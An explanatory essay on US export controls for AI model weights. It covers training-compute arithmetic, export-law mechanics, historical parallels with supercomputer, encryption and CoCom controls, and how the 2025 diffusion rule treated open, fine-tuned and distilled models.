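# Export Controls on AI Model Weights and the Falling Cost of Rebuilding Capabilities

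## Model weights and the basics of export control

Export controls are laws that restrict what people and companies may send, sell or disclose to foreigners. Governments wrote the early ones for weapons and later added civilian goods with military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the advanced chips that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI), largely to keep them from China. Governments can also control trained AI models by restricting the export of their weights, the numbers that make up a model. The US Department of Commerce wrote a rule to that effect in January 2025, never enforced it, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, as its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) recorded in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Whether such a control can work depends partly on what a model physically is and partly on what American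 law counts as an export.

### What weights are

The AI models at issue are very large mathematical functions that predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Software splits the text into tokens, converts them to numbers, and puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions to produce the prediction. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that the software multiplies by. They start as random values, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions on enormous amounts of text. Nobody can work out the finished values without doing this training or something close to it.

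*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) includes in its definition of weights the property that matters for export control: anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, notes in a footnote that the holder also needs the architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. But the architecture is a fairly short piece of code and often closely resembles a published design.

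A weight typically takes up one or two bytes of storage, so a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at most. That fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit internet connection in about four and a half hours. The copy works exactly as well as the original, which the developer still has. A developer may spend billions of dollars on chips, electricity, data, salaries and failed experiments to find the right values for the weights, but storing them costs almost nothing. A state that steals the weights needs only computers to run the model, whereas if it stole the drawings of a jet engine, it would still have to build the engine.

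An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, though the developer often withholds the training data and training code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and usually sells access through a hosted service, so customers send questions over the internet and receive answers without receiving the weights. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. Comparisons usually count only released models, because outsiders cannot measure the stronger ones that leading companies keep private.

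### What it takes to train, alter and run a model

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A rule of thumb gives it from two quantities:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations the computer does per weight for each token during training. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how the weight should change takes about four more. The European Commission's guidelines for AI providers, quoted in *Training compute* (Sayssa, 2025), rely on the same proportionality.

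PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces some of the Commission's examples. One is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens of text. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives the Commission's figure of about 7.5 × 10²² operations. Another model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and 6.5 × 10²³ operations, which implies that each chip performed roughly 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed, a single chip would need almost five years to train the 3.8-billion-parameter model, and a thousand chips would need less than two days.

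Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small amount of data. The factor of six still applies, but to far fewer tokens. Inference means running a trained model to get answers, and it needs only the two operations per weight that go into a prediction. For the same 3.8-billion-parameter model, with a modest fine-tuning job and a longish answer picked for illustration, the arithmetic looks like this:

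| Task | Tokens | Operations | Time on one chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training from scratch | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | almost 5 years |
| Fine-tuning | 10 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | about 8 minutes |
| Inference, one answer | 1,000 | 7.6 × 10¹² | about a sixtieth of a second |

The last two times are underestimates, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory. Memory also sets the minimum hardware, since running a model at a useful speed requires holding all its weights in the chips' fast memory. At two bytes per weight, the small model needs 7.6 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte chip, while a trillion-parameter model needs 25 such chips just to hold its weights. Conventional fine-tuning takes several times more memory, because the computer keeps extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. A stolen frontier model would therefore be of little use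 on a laptop, but a few dozen chips could run it, which is a tiny fraction of what its developer needed for training. Running it for a whole country's users would take far more computation. Ten billion answers of a thousand tokens each take about as many operations as the original training did, and a popular service can reach that number.

Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and for those models it makes sense to count only these active parameters in the formula. The formula also covers a single training run and leaves out the experiments that came before it, so it understates the compute that the first developer to reach a capability needed.

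### How US export law works

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes how three US government departments divide the work of export control. The Treasury runs sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. Commercial AI falls mainly under Commerce. Congress granted the authority for these dual-use controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

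An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning within American jurisdiction. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this covers anything located in the United States, anything of US origin wherever it is, foreign products with more than a set share of controlled US content (usually 10 or 25 percent, depending on the destination), and some foreign products made using American technology. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license for export.

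The next step is to check the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number. In 3A090, an entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. The January 2025 rule added 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models, with 4 for computers and E for technology. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this entry has been removed. The entry and the destination country determine whether the exporter needs a licence, which is government permission for a given export. BIS decides applications under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review.

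Items without their own entry on the control list are designated EAR99 and can mostly be exported without a licence. The exceptions depend on who receives the item and what they will use it for. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence, and it restricts exports for certain military and intelligence uses. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public rulemaking. Commerce used such a letter for its June 2026 order to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and has since withdrawn the order.

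Sending a file abroad is an export. So is the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that this rule does not apply to US citizens, US permanent residents or people with protected status. A strict control on weights would therefore first affect a developer's own staff. Rozenshtein observes that ordinary customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, whereas foreign researchers at the company may work with them every day. However, sending unclassified technology abroad under strong end-to-end encryption is not an export, provided the owner does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. Handing over the key, knowing that this will release the contents,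 requires the same authorisation as handing over the technology itself.

Remote use fits these definitions poorly. BIS has historically held that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners use software on an American server, so long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the related position on cloud computing to an advisory opinion of January 2009. For most of the life of the EAR, then, restricting the export of a file has not by itself restricted its remote use.

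The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to goods that have never entered the United States. The rule has several versions, but under all of them a foreign-made item must pass two tests to be subject to the EAR. It must be the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. It must also meet a condition about where it is going or who will use it. Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an advanced AI chip to a non-American design, using machines that derive from listed American technology. The version of the rule for advanced computing applies to destinations worldwide, so BIS can require a licence for the sale even if the buyer and seller are both foreign. American chipmaking tools are a chokepoint, an input that so few can supply that withholding it has an effect. The rule is effective because leading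 chip factories cannot easily do without those tools.

Under the published exclusion, unclassified technology or software is not subject to the EAR once someone has "made [it] available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists posting on a public internet site as one way to do this. A neighbouring provision exempts the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, but the results come back under the EAR if a company decides to keep them proprietary. Whether a model's weights are subject to the EAR can therefore depend on whether their developer posts them. Harvard Law Review connects the published exclusion with the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. Despite the exclusion, BIS still controls some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that are ready for a machine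 to use in making a gun.

Congress acknowledged in the Act's statement of policy that when one country alone controls an item buyers can easily get abroad, the control is usually less effective at keeping it from them. The statement calls for using such controls only to protect specific US security and foreign policy interests. Before controlling an emerging technology, Commerce must also weigh how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the US, and how well the control would limit its spread. Cremean applies these tests and concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, though listing some of it may yet be justified as the technology evolves.

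### Four ways around a refusal

A government or company that cannot lawfully obtain a model's weights may still get its capabilities in four ways. The developer may publish the weights, after which anyone can download them. An insider may leak them, or an intruder may steal them. If the model is offered as a hosted service, the government or company may collect its answers in bulk and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Finally, other developers may build an equally capable model with their own data, chips and staff, and then share it, sell it or use it themselves.

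## The argument that controls on weights erode

Leaks and thefts defeat a control by letting the weights themselves out. Critics of controls on weights make a broader argument, which would hold even if developers kept every closed model perfectly secure. It has four premises:

1. Whoever holds a model's weights has its capabilities, so withholding the weights withholds the capabilities.
2. A rival can rebuild those capabilities from something it can already obtain, at a small share of what they first cost.
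3. That starting point, which may be a public model, a hosted model's answers or published research, lies outside the control's reach.
4. The rival finishes rebuilding before the capabilities lose their importance.

If all four hold, a control on weights achieves only a delay. Critics usually add that the delay shrinks with each generation of models. This further claim assumes that starting points improve, or rebuilding gets cheaper, fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of matching stronger models.

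There is a serious objection to each premise. A government that controls the chips might deny a capability even to someone who already has the weights. A rebuilt model may match the original on the tests its makers had in mind but fall short on harder work, and its low cost leaves out what somebody else spent on the starting point. Nobody can recall public weights, but a government may be able to influence a developer's decision to publish them or limit who can query a hosted model. Finally, the first few months may matter most, for instance if software companies can use that time to fix flaws before attackers have a model that finds them.

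### Cost, lag and delay

The reconstitution cost of a capability is the money, computing and time needed to rebuild it from what is already available, without the controlled weights. It depends on who is rebuilding and when. It is lower for a company with a thousand idle chips and experienced engineers than for one with neither, and it falls for both if someone publishes a better model.

The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in a given group of models, such as open-weight ones. It normally starts when a developer releases the first model with the capability. The lag is longer if it starts when the developer first has such a model in private.

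A rival may trail for reasons unrelated to export law, so its lag can be longer than the delay that a control causes. Suppose a capability appears in January. Without a control, the developer would have licensed the weights to a foreign company in March. With the control, that company rebuilds the capability by December. The lag is eleven months, and the control accounts for nine of them. Suppose the next generation follows the same schedule, but the company finishes rebuilding in June. The control now causes a delay of only three months, so it has eroded. It has failed if the company finishes by March, because it then causes no delay.

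Developers of closed models already withhold the weights for commercial reasons. A legal control on such a model therefore adds delay only if the developer would otherwise have shared the weights, published them or guarded them less carefully.

Fine-tuning a weak public model to do a particular job is poor evidence that anyone can match the best closed model across the board, because fine-tuning mostly sharpens or redirects abilities that a model already has. The distinction matters because governments may want different things from a control. A control meant to deny one dangerous use stops working once any model adequate for that use is available, however far it is behind the leaders, but a control can still help preserve a lead after many such uses can no longer be denied.

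*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises a joint British and American government assessment, from July 2026, of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to attack, Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. On 41 recent flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so for an average of twenty flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. It was therefore already too late to keep automated attacks on weakly defended networks entirely out of general circulation, although the American lead in harder attacks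 was still large.

### Supercomputers and the lower bound of controllability

American officials had a similar problem with computers. Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled nearly all computer exports to communist countries. Then manufacturers around the world began making millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of them. Officials still had to distinguish ordinary computers from supercomputers. From 1984, the United States and Japan, the two main producers, jointly controlled a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, which was calculated from a computer's hardware using a formula.

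The Commerce and Defense Departments later commissioned a study of where the limit should be. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, reasoned that a threshold T makes sense only if

max(U, F) < T < R

Here U is the performance of the most powerful computer that governments cannot realistically stop from spreading, and F is the performance of the most powerful computer that countries of concern already have. The larger of the two is the lower bound of controllability. A threshold below it would restrict computers that those countries can get anyway. R is the smallest amount of computing power required by any militarily important task above that bound. A threshold above R would leave some computers capable of that task uncontrolled. If no important task needs more than the lower bound, there is no sensible place for a threshold.

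To estimate U, the study looked at features such as a computer's size, the number sold, the variety of sales channels and how easily buyers could upgrade it, and allowed up to two years after launch for a market to mature. This gave a lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. One cluster of military research tasks began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a cluster of operational tasks, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. This left room for a threshold between the lower bound and the two clusters, but Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, above the start of both clusters. Better algorithms were also narrowing the gap by reducing the computing that a given task needs, and only new and more demanding tasks could reopen it.

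*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) records how the limit changed. From 1996, the figures below apply to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Military buyers there faced lower limits until the government dropped the distinction in 2000.

| Date of rule or announcement | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
| --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 |
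| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. The 2002 limit matched the rating of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, whose launch reportedly prompted the change. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so an office computer could exceed the level at which a Chinese university had needed a licence eight years earlier.

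The government repeatedly relaxed the controls, but that does not prove it had to. Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), thought the evidence for the 1996 change was weak. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford study had no empirical support for calling computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable, and that it had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. American manufacturers' subsidiaries dominated the overseas market, and Japan, Germany and Britain had their own controls. GAO concluded that China and Russia could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Computers were called uncontrollable partly because nobody was willing to pay to track them. The number of licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and in the same period 17 computers went illegally to a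 Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

By the end of the decade the sceptics of control had a better argument, that buyers could link many small computers into a large one. GAO's *Export Controls* of December 2000 called the system ineffective because it limited individual machines and could not stop a country from combining uncontrolled ones to exceed 28,000 MTOPS. But much of the reconstitution cost was in the know-how needed to link them well. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, pointed out that Intel built its parallel supercomputers largely from ordinary parts but spent hundreds of person-years on the software to coordinate them, without which the hardware was "all but useless". In 1998 the Stanford group's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* judged the controls still viable but much weaker than before,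 which is erosion in the sense defined above.

The lower bound also applies to weights. A control on a model is pointless if rivals can download an equally good one or have already trained one, and it does little if the feared use needs only a weaker model. Better training methods have the same role here as better algorithms had for R, since they let smaller models do what once took larger ones.

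The analogy is weaker in other respects. A laboratory that smuggles in 17 computers gains only those machines, whereas one leaked copy of a model's weights can supply everyone who has the hardware to run it. The lower bound for computers rose because of a mass market in which dozens of vendors sold millions of machines, and no single company could have withheld them. The bound for AI models rises when one of a fairly small number of developers publishes its weights, so it moves in jumps and could stall if those developers stopped publishing. MTOPS, though flawed, described the machine being exported. Training compute, the usual measure for models, describes how much computation went into producing the weights, and two models with the same figure can differ greatly in capability.

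### Encryption

Encryption software is closer to weights in one respect: anyone can copy it. Until 1996 the United States classed it with weapons. Diffie and Landau (2000) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the law on weapons exports let officials refuse a sale even when the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere.

The rules depended on the length of the key, the secret number that scrambles and unscrambles a message. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing the key. In 1992 the government agreed to quick approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could try all of the roughly one trillion 40-bit keys in about a month. Trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 65,000 times as long.

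Meanwhile Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no experience in cryptography, had written Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email program with far longer keys. It spread abroad although people had uploaded it only to American sites. By September 1992, Zimmermann recalls, he and a group of volunteers had released a second version in ten foreign languages. The Justice Department investigated him for three years before dropping the case in early 1996. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that the State Department had told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could freely export a book containing encryption code but not a floppy disk containing the same code. MIT Press published PGP's code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government did not stop it.

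The control kept much of its force even after that. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and many found it too costly to maintain a strong version for customers at home and a weak one for everyone else, so they often sold weak encryption to both. A determined foreigner could get strong encryption from the early 1990s, but most people kept using whatever came with their software. This suited the intelligence agencies, which scan communications in bulk and have a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. Diffie and Landau opposed the policy and worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from its end, yet they judge that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

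The controls on encryption then loosened quickly. In September 1998 the US government relaxed the rules for 56-bit products, but by then customers wanted 128 bits. Regulations issued in January 2000 made key length largely irrelevant and let companies export retail products after a single technical review, although many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence. The European Union freed trade in encryption among its members and close partners that June, and the United States matched the change in July. According to *Crypto Law Survey* (Koops 2005), the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser successor to the Cold War control body, dropped their 64-bit limit on mass-market products in December.

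Foreign availability was only one of the reasons. Internet commerce needed strong encryption, and the American government wanted it in the commercial products it bought. Programmers abroad could add encryption to open-source software that had been exported from the United States without it. Lawsuits over whether code counts as speech had mixed results, but they put the rules in legal doubt. Kehl and colleagues cite a 1998 forecast by the Economic Strategy Institute that the controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. The range was very wide, but the forecast gave companies and their allies in Congress a figure to campaign with.

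The story fits AI when developers publish weights. Anyone can copy a posted file, so rules that assume an identifiable manufacturer and customer do little to control it. The story also suggests judging a control on weights by whom it is meant to stop, since a measure that a foreign intelligence service can get around may still keep a capability away from most people for years.

The analogy with encryption fails because a frontier model is far more expensive to rebuild. Encryption needed no scarce hardware, since any personal computer could run PGP, and strong encryption took hardly more computing power than weak encryption. The central ideas had been public since 1976, so one competent programmer could rebuild the capability from published research. No programmer can rebuild a frontier model that way. PGP's code fitted into a book, whereas a trillion weights printed at 500 to a page would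 fill two billion pages, and research papers do not contain them. Once an encryption key is too long for anyone to guess, a longer one adds little security, so developers who caught up did not fall behind again, but an AI developer that matches this year's best model may be behind again next year.

### CoCom and the allies

Both controls depended on other countries, since a US refusal achieves little if Japan or France approves the same sale. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated refusals through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom rested on an informal understanding, not a treaty, but its members kept a common list of controlled items and could block one another's exports.

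CoCom probably did slow the Soviet Union down. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of its lessons for controls on China, collects the main estimates. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated from a Soviet defector's documents that Moscow's efforts to acquire Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Both figures come from an agency with an interest in strict controls. They also measure the whole lead rather than the controls' share of it, and much of the lead came from the Soviet economy's own failings. Soviet factories often lacked the capability to make good use of the technology they bought or stole. In one chemical plant, managers made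 the British exporters rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three anticlockwise turns. *Hard Then, Harder Now* warns against expecting the same of China, whose companies have absorbed foreign technology well and built on it.

Cooperation weakened over the decades. Members could ask for exceptions, and in the 1970s they, including the United States, were requesting thousands a year. Each lapse made the next easier to justify. The Japanese company Toshiba refused Soviet requests for advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar ones. It then joined a Norwegian company in a sale that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. American analysts discovered the sale in 1987. The United States also strained cooperation by tightening and loosening controls to punish or reward Soviet conduct, when its partners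 had agreed only to restrict military technology. Sometimes the United States wanted looser controls than its allies did. In 1993 it decided on its own to raise the supercomputer limit to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan protested and would go no higher than 1,500.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and is much weaker. Each member makes its own licensing decisions, and none can veto another's. Russia is a member, while China is neither a member nor an agreed target of its controls.

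Even a revived CoCom would leave a large gap in controls on weights. The original could work because its members included the main suppliers of what the Soviet Union wanted. Today Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba lead in open-weight models, so Washington and its allies could not control access to those models even if they agreed on everything. Acting alone may make matters worse. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski advise those countries to keep open-weight models in reserve, which would give developers more reason to keep publishing them.

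## Which weights a control can legally reach

The argument's third premise, that the control does not cover a rival's starting point, depends on how the law defines what it controls. The most detailed definition by American officials is 4E091, the entry for model weights in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS never enforced the entry, but its drafters had to decide how to treat compressed copies, fine-tuned models, models trained on another model's answers and models that anyone can download. Whoever writes the next rule will face the same decisions.

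### The January 2025 rule

The entry covered the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, unless an exclusion applied. Performing 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 H100 chips about 24 days at the speed in the European Commission's example. BIS called training compute a reasonable proxy for performance, and developers normally set the amount before training begins. BIS thought a lower threshold would be ineffective because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. It expected models trained with 10²⁶ operations to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) adds that BIS did not believe any model met the criteria yet.

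Developers had to count all training, including later fine-tuning, but not collecting and cleaning the data. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the initial training and 2 × 10²⁵ for later fine-tuning would have crossed the threshold.

Exporting such weights required a licence for every country, and BIS would presume denial for most of them. It argued that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model can do. An exception let companies headquartered in 18 allied countries and territories, from Australia to the United Kingdom, receive the weights without a licence anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Outside the 18, they had to keep the weights in a facility with vetted staff, dedicated machines and limits on how fast data could leave. The exception depended on where the parent company had its headquarters.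 A Japanese bank could have taken the weights to its Singapore office, but a Singaporean bank would have needed a licence to take them to its Tokyo office. The list also left out some NATO members, including Poland and Portugal.

BIS exempted permanent employees of American and listed allied companies from the deemed-export requirement, so an American developer could have kept employing Chinese engineers to work on its weights. Customers anywhere could also have kept using hosted models, because BIS placed no new restrictions on that use.

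The rule also reached models trained abroad. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the amended regulations, includes a new foreign direct product rule for weights. A model that met the definition and was trained outside the United States fell under American jurisdiction if the chips or servers used to train it were subject to the EAR and on a list of advanced computing items, regardless of who had designed or made them. Because nearly all leading AI chips are made with American tools, this covered far more than chips of American design. A French developer that trained a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a Brazilian company, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

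The same jurisdiction legally extended to a closed model that a Chinese company trained in China on such chips, but it would have been hard to enforce there because BIS could not have inspected the training records. In practice, BIS would have had to put pressure on the company by threatening its suppliers and foreign partners.

### A threshold that rises with the best published model

BIS left published weights out of the control. It knew of no open-weight model that had been trained with 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now", citing small companies that build translation tools on them and researchers who test them for dangers.

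BIS then exempted closed models that were no better than the best open one. It reasoned that anyone with bad intentions could download the open model and would have no incentive to steal a weaker closed one. This is the lower bound of controllability from the supercomputer debate. The threshold was meant to rise without a new regulation whenever someone published a stronger open model.

A closed model was outside the control if its training took fewer operations than

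max(10²⁶, P)

Here P is the number of operations needed, using the most efficient published training methods, to match the best published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. If P were 3 × 10²⁶, a developer could freely export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations but would need a licence for one trained with 5 × 10²⁶. Exporters could rely on official guidance about P or ask BIS to classify their model. BIS also specified that P should not fall when algorithms improve. Otherwise a newly published training method could bring a model under control after its developer had sent it abroad.

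P measures computation, but the aim was to compare capabilities. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model as good as the best closed one, along with a recipe that needs only 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Read literally, the rule gives that model a P of 5 × 10²⁵, so the threshold stays at 10²⁶. An American model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would still need a licence, although anyone could download an equally capable one. BIS might have avoided this result with a generous reading of the clause that stops P from falling. Otherwise, the threshold would not have risen in response to excellent open models that take little computation to train, which erode a control fastest.

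The rule could also have missed a model well ahead of anything public. BIS acknowledged that closed developers have proprietary methods that get more capability from the same computation. A developer with good enough methods could have trained such a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and exported it without a licence.

### Hard cases

The table applies the definition to some less obvious models. It assumes that P is below 10²⁶.

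| Model | Operations counted | Controlled under 4E091? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compressed copy of a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Open model (9 × 10²⁵) with private fine-tuning of 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | No |
| The same open model with private fine-tuning of 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Small model (2 × 10²⁴), a fifth of its training on unpublished answers from a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ | Just over 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
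| The same small model, with 9 percent of its training on those answers | 2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Any model whose weights a foreign company has published | Irrelevant | No |

A compressed copy is the easiest case. Engineers often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights so that they take up less storage. Going from two bytes per weight to half a byte makes the file a quarter of the size and usually reduces the model's capability only slightly. Since the definition depends on how much training went into the model, quantising it doesn't change whether it is controlled. For models from abroad, the regulations explicitly keep a controlled model under control after fine-tuning or quantisation, and BIS explained that this applies even if the later work is done on uncontrolled hardware.

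A model derived from published weights stayed exempt as long as the additional training took no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of P, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry says 2.5 × 10²⁵.) Ten thousand H100s would need about two months to perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly a hundred million times the computation used in the fine-tuning job described earlier, and more than 300 times what it took to train the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. BIS therefore in effect left private adaptations of public models uncontrolled, except for a few enormous ones. A developer could apparently also have gained a new allowance by publishing its fine-tuned model, since the exemption would then have applied to anything derived from that version.

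BIS treated distillation much more strictly. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train it. This is why the small model's count in the table jumps from 2 × 10²⁴ operations to a hundred times as many when the other model's answers rise from 9 to 20 percent of its training.

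Counting inherited computation makes sense as an answer to reconstitution, because much of what the small model can do comes from computation that somebody else paid for. But the provision would have been hardest on honest companies. AI developers commonly distil their own large models into small, cheap ones. Such a model could be much weaker than the best open model and still need a licence, because the inherited operations would also put it above P. A company that secretly copied a rival's model would have been unlikely to report itself, and officials cannot see what share of a training run used somebody else's answers. A company that wanted to comply might not have known how much computation went into another developer's closed model. The provision also would not have applied to answers that someone had already published as a dataset.

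The exclusion does not depend on who publishes the weights or where, so weights first published abroad were outside the control. An American company could download a Chinese open-weight model, fine-tune it within the allowance and export the result. WilmerHale said the exclusion would cover many open-weight models, depending on their licence terms. A developer that lets anyone download its weights but forbids sharing copies may not have published them in the legal sense.

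### Rescission and the powers that remained

Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) reports that BIS promised a replacement and issued new guidance the same day. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, later pointed out that BIS had not published a formal rescission notice, so the regulations still contained the provisions that officials had been told not to enforce. The provisions remained there until the formal rescission in November 2026.

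The government could still restrict closed weights through the EAR's general limits on recipients and military uses, or by a letter to a single developer, like the one to Anthropic in June 2026. Guidance issued in May 2025 extended the same approach to computing. Kharon, which sells data on sanctions and trade risks, reports that supplying American chips or cloud services to train or run models for companies headquartered in China may require a licence. This applies if the supplier knows, from public information or from the customer, of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

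These powers depend on who receives an item and how they will use it, so regulators don't have to choose a threshold number of operations. They also give developers much less warning, because a company could check in advance whether its training would exceed 10²⁶ operations but can't predict whether it will receive a letter.

### Could publication need a licence?

None of these powers helps much after weights are published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once weights are public and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. The last opportunity to control the weights themselves is just before their developer posts them.

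The 2025 rule did not restrict publication. Its guidelines for data centres included an "Exemption for Intentional Publication", under which nothing in the guidelines could prevent a company from publishing weights, data or code. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to give its weights to one company in Brazil, but not to publish them to the whole world. This is hard to defend as a security measure, though commercial interest would have stopped most developers from publishing just to avoid the licence requirement, since a company that has spent billions on a model does not usually give it away.

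BIS could change this by amending its own regulations, which already deny the published exclusion to some encryption software and gun files. It said its leniency towards open weights was based on current risks, which it undertook to keep monitoring. BIS could go further by requiring a licence for each foreign download, which would force developers to check every user's identity. According to an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, such checks would destroy open access and probably stifle American innovation, while doing little about foreign risks or misuse at home. BIS could instead require a single licence before publication, which would be simpler to run, but American courts distrust this kind of rule most.

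The main case is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the version that programmers write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another, so it can be speech even though a computer can also run it. Requiring official permission to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken.

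Prior restraints can be lawful, but a licensing system for speech needs the safeguards the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time. To stop publication, they must go to court themselves and carry the burden of proof, and the court must rule promptly. The encryption rules had no firm deadline and offered no judicial review of a refusal, so the panel struck them down. The Export Control Reform Act still exempts most BIS decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. A new requirement to get a licence before publishing would have the same weakness unless it included the missing safeguards.

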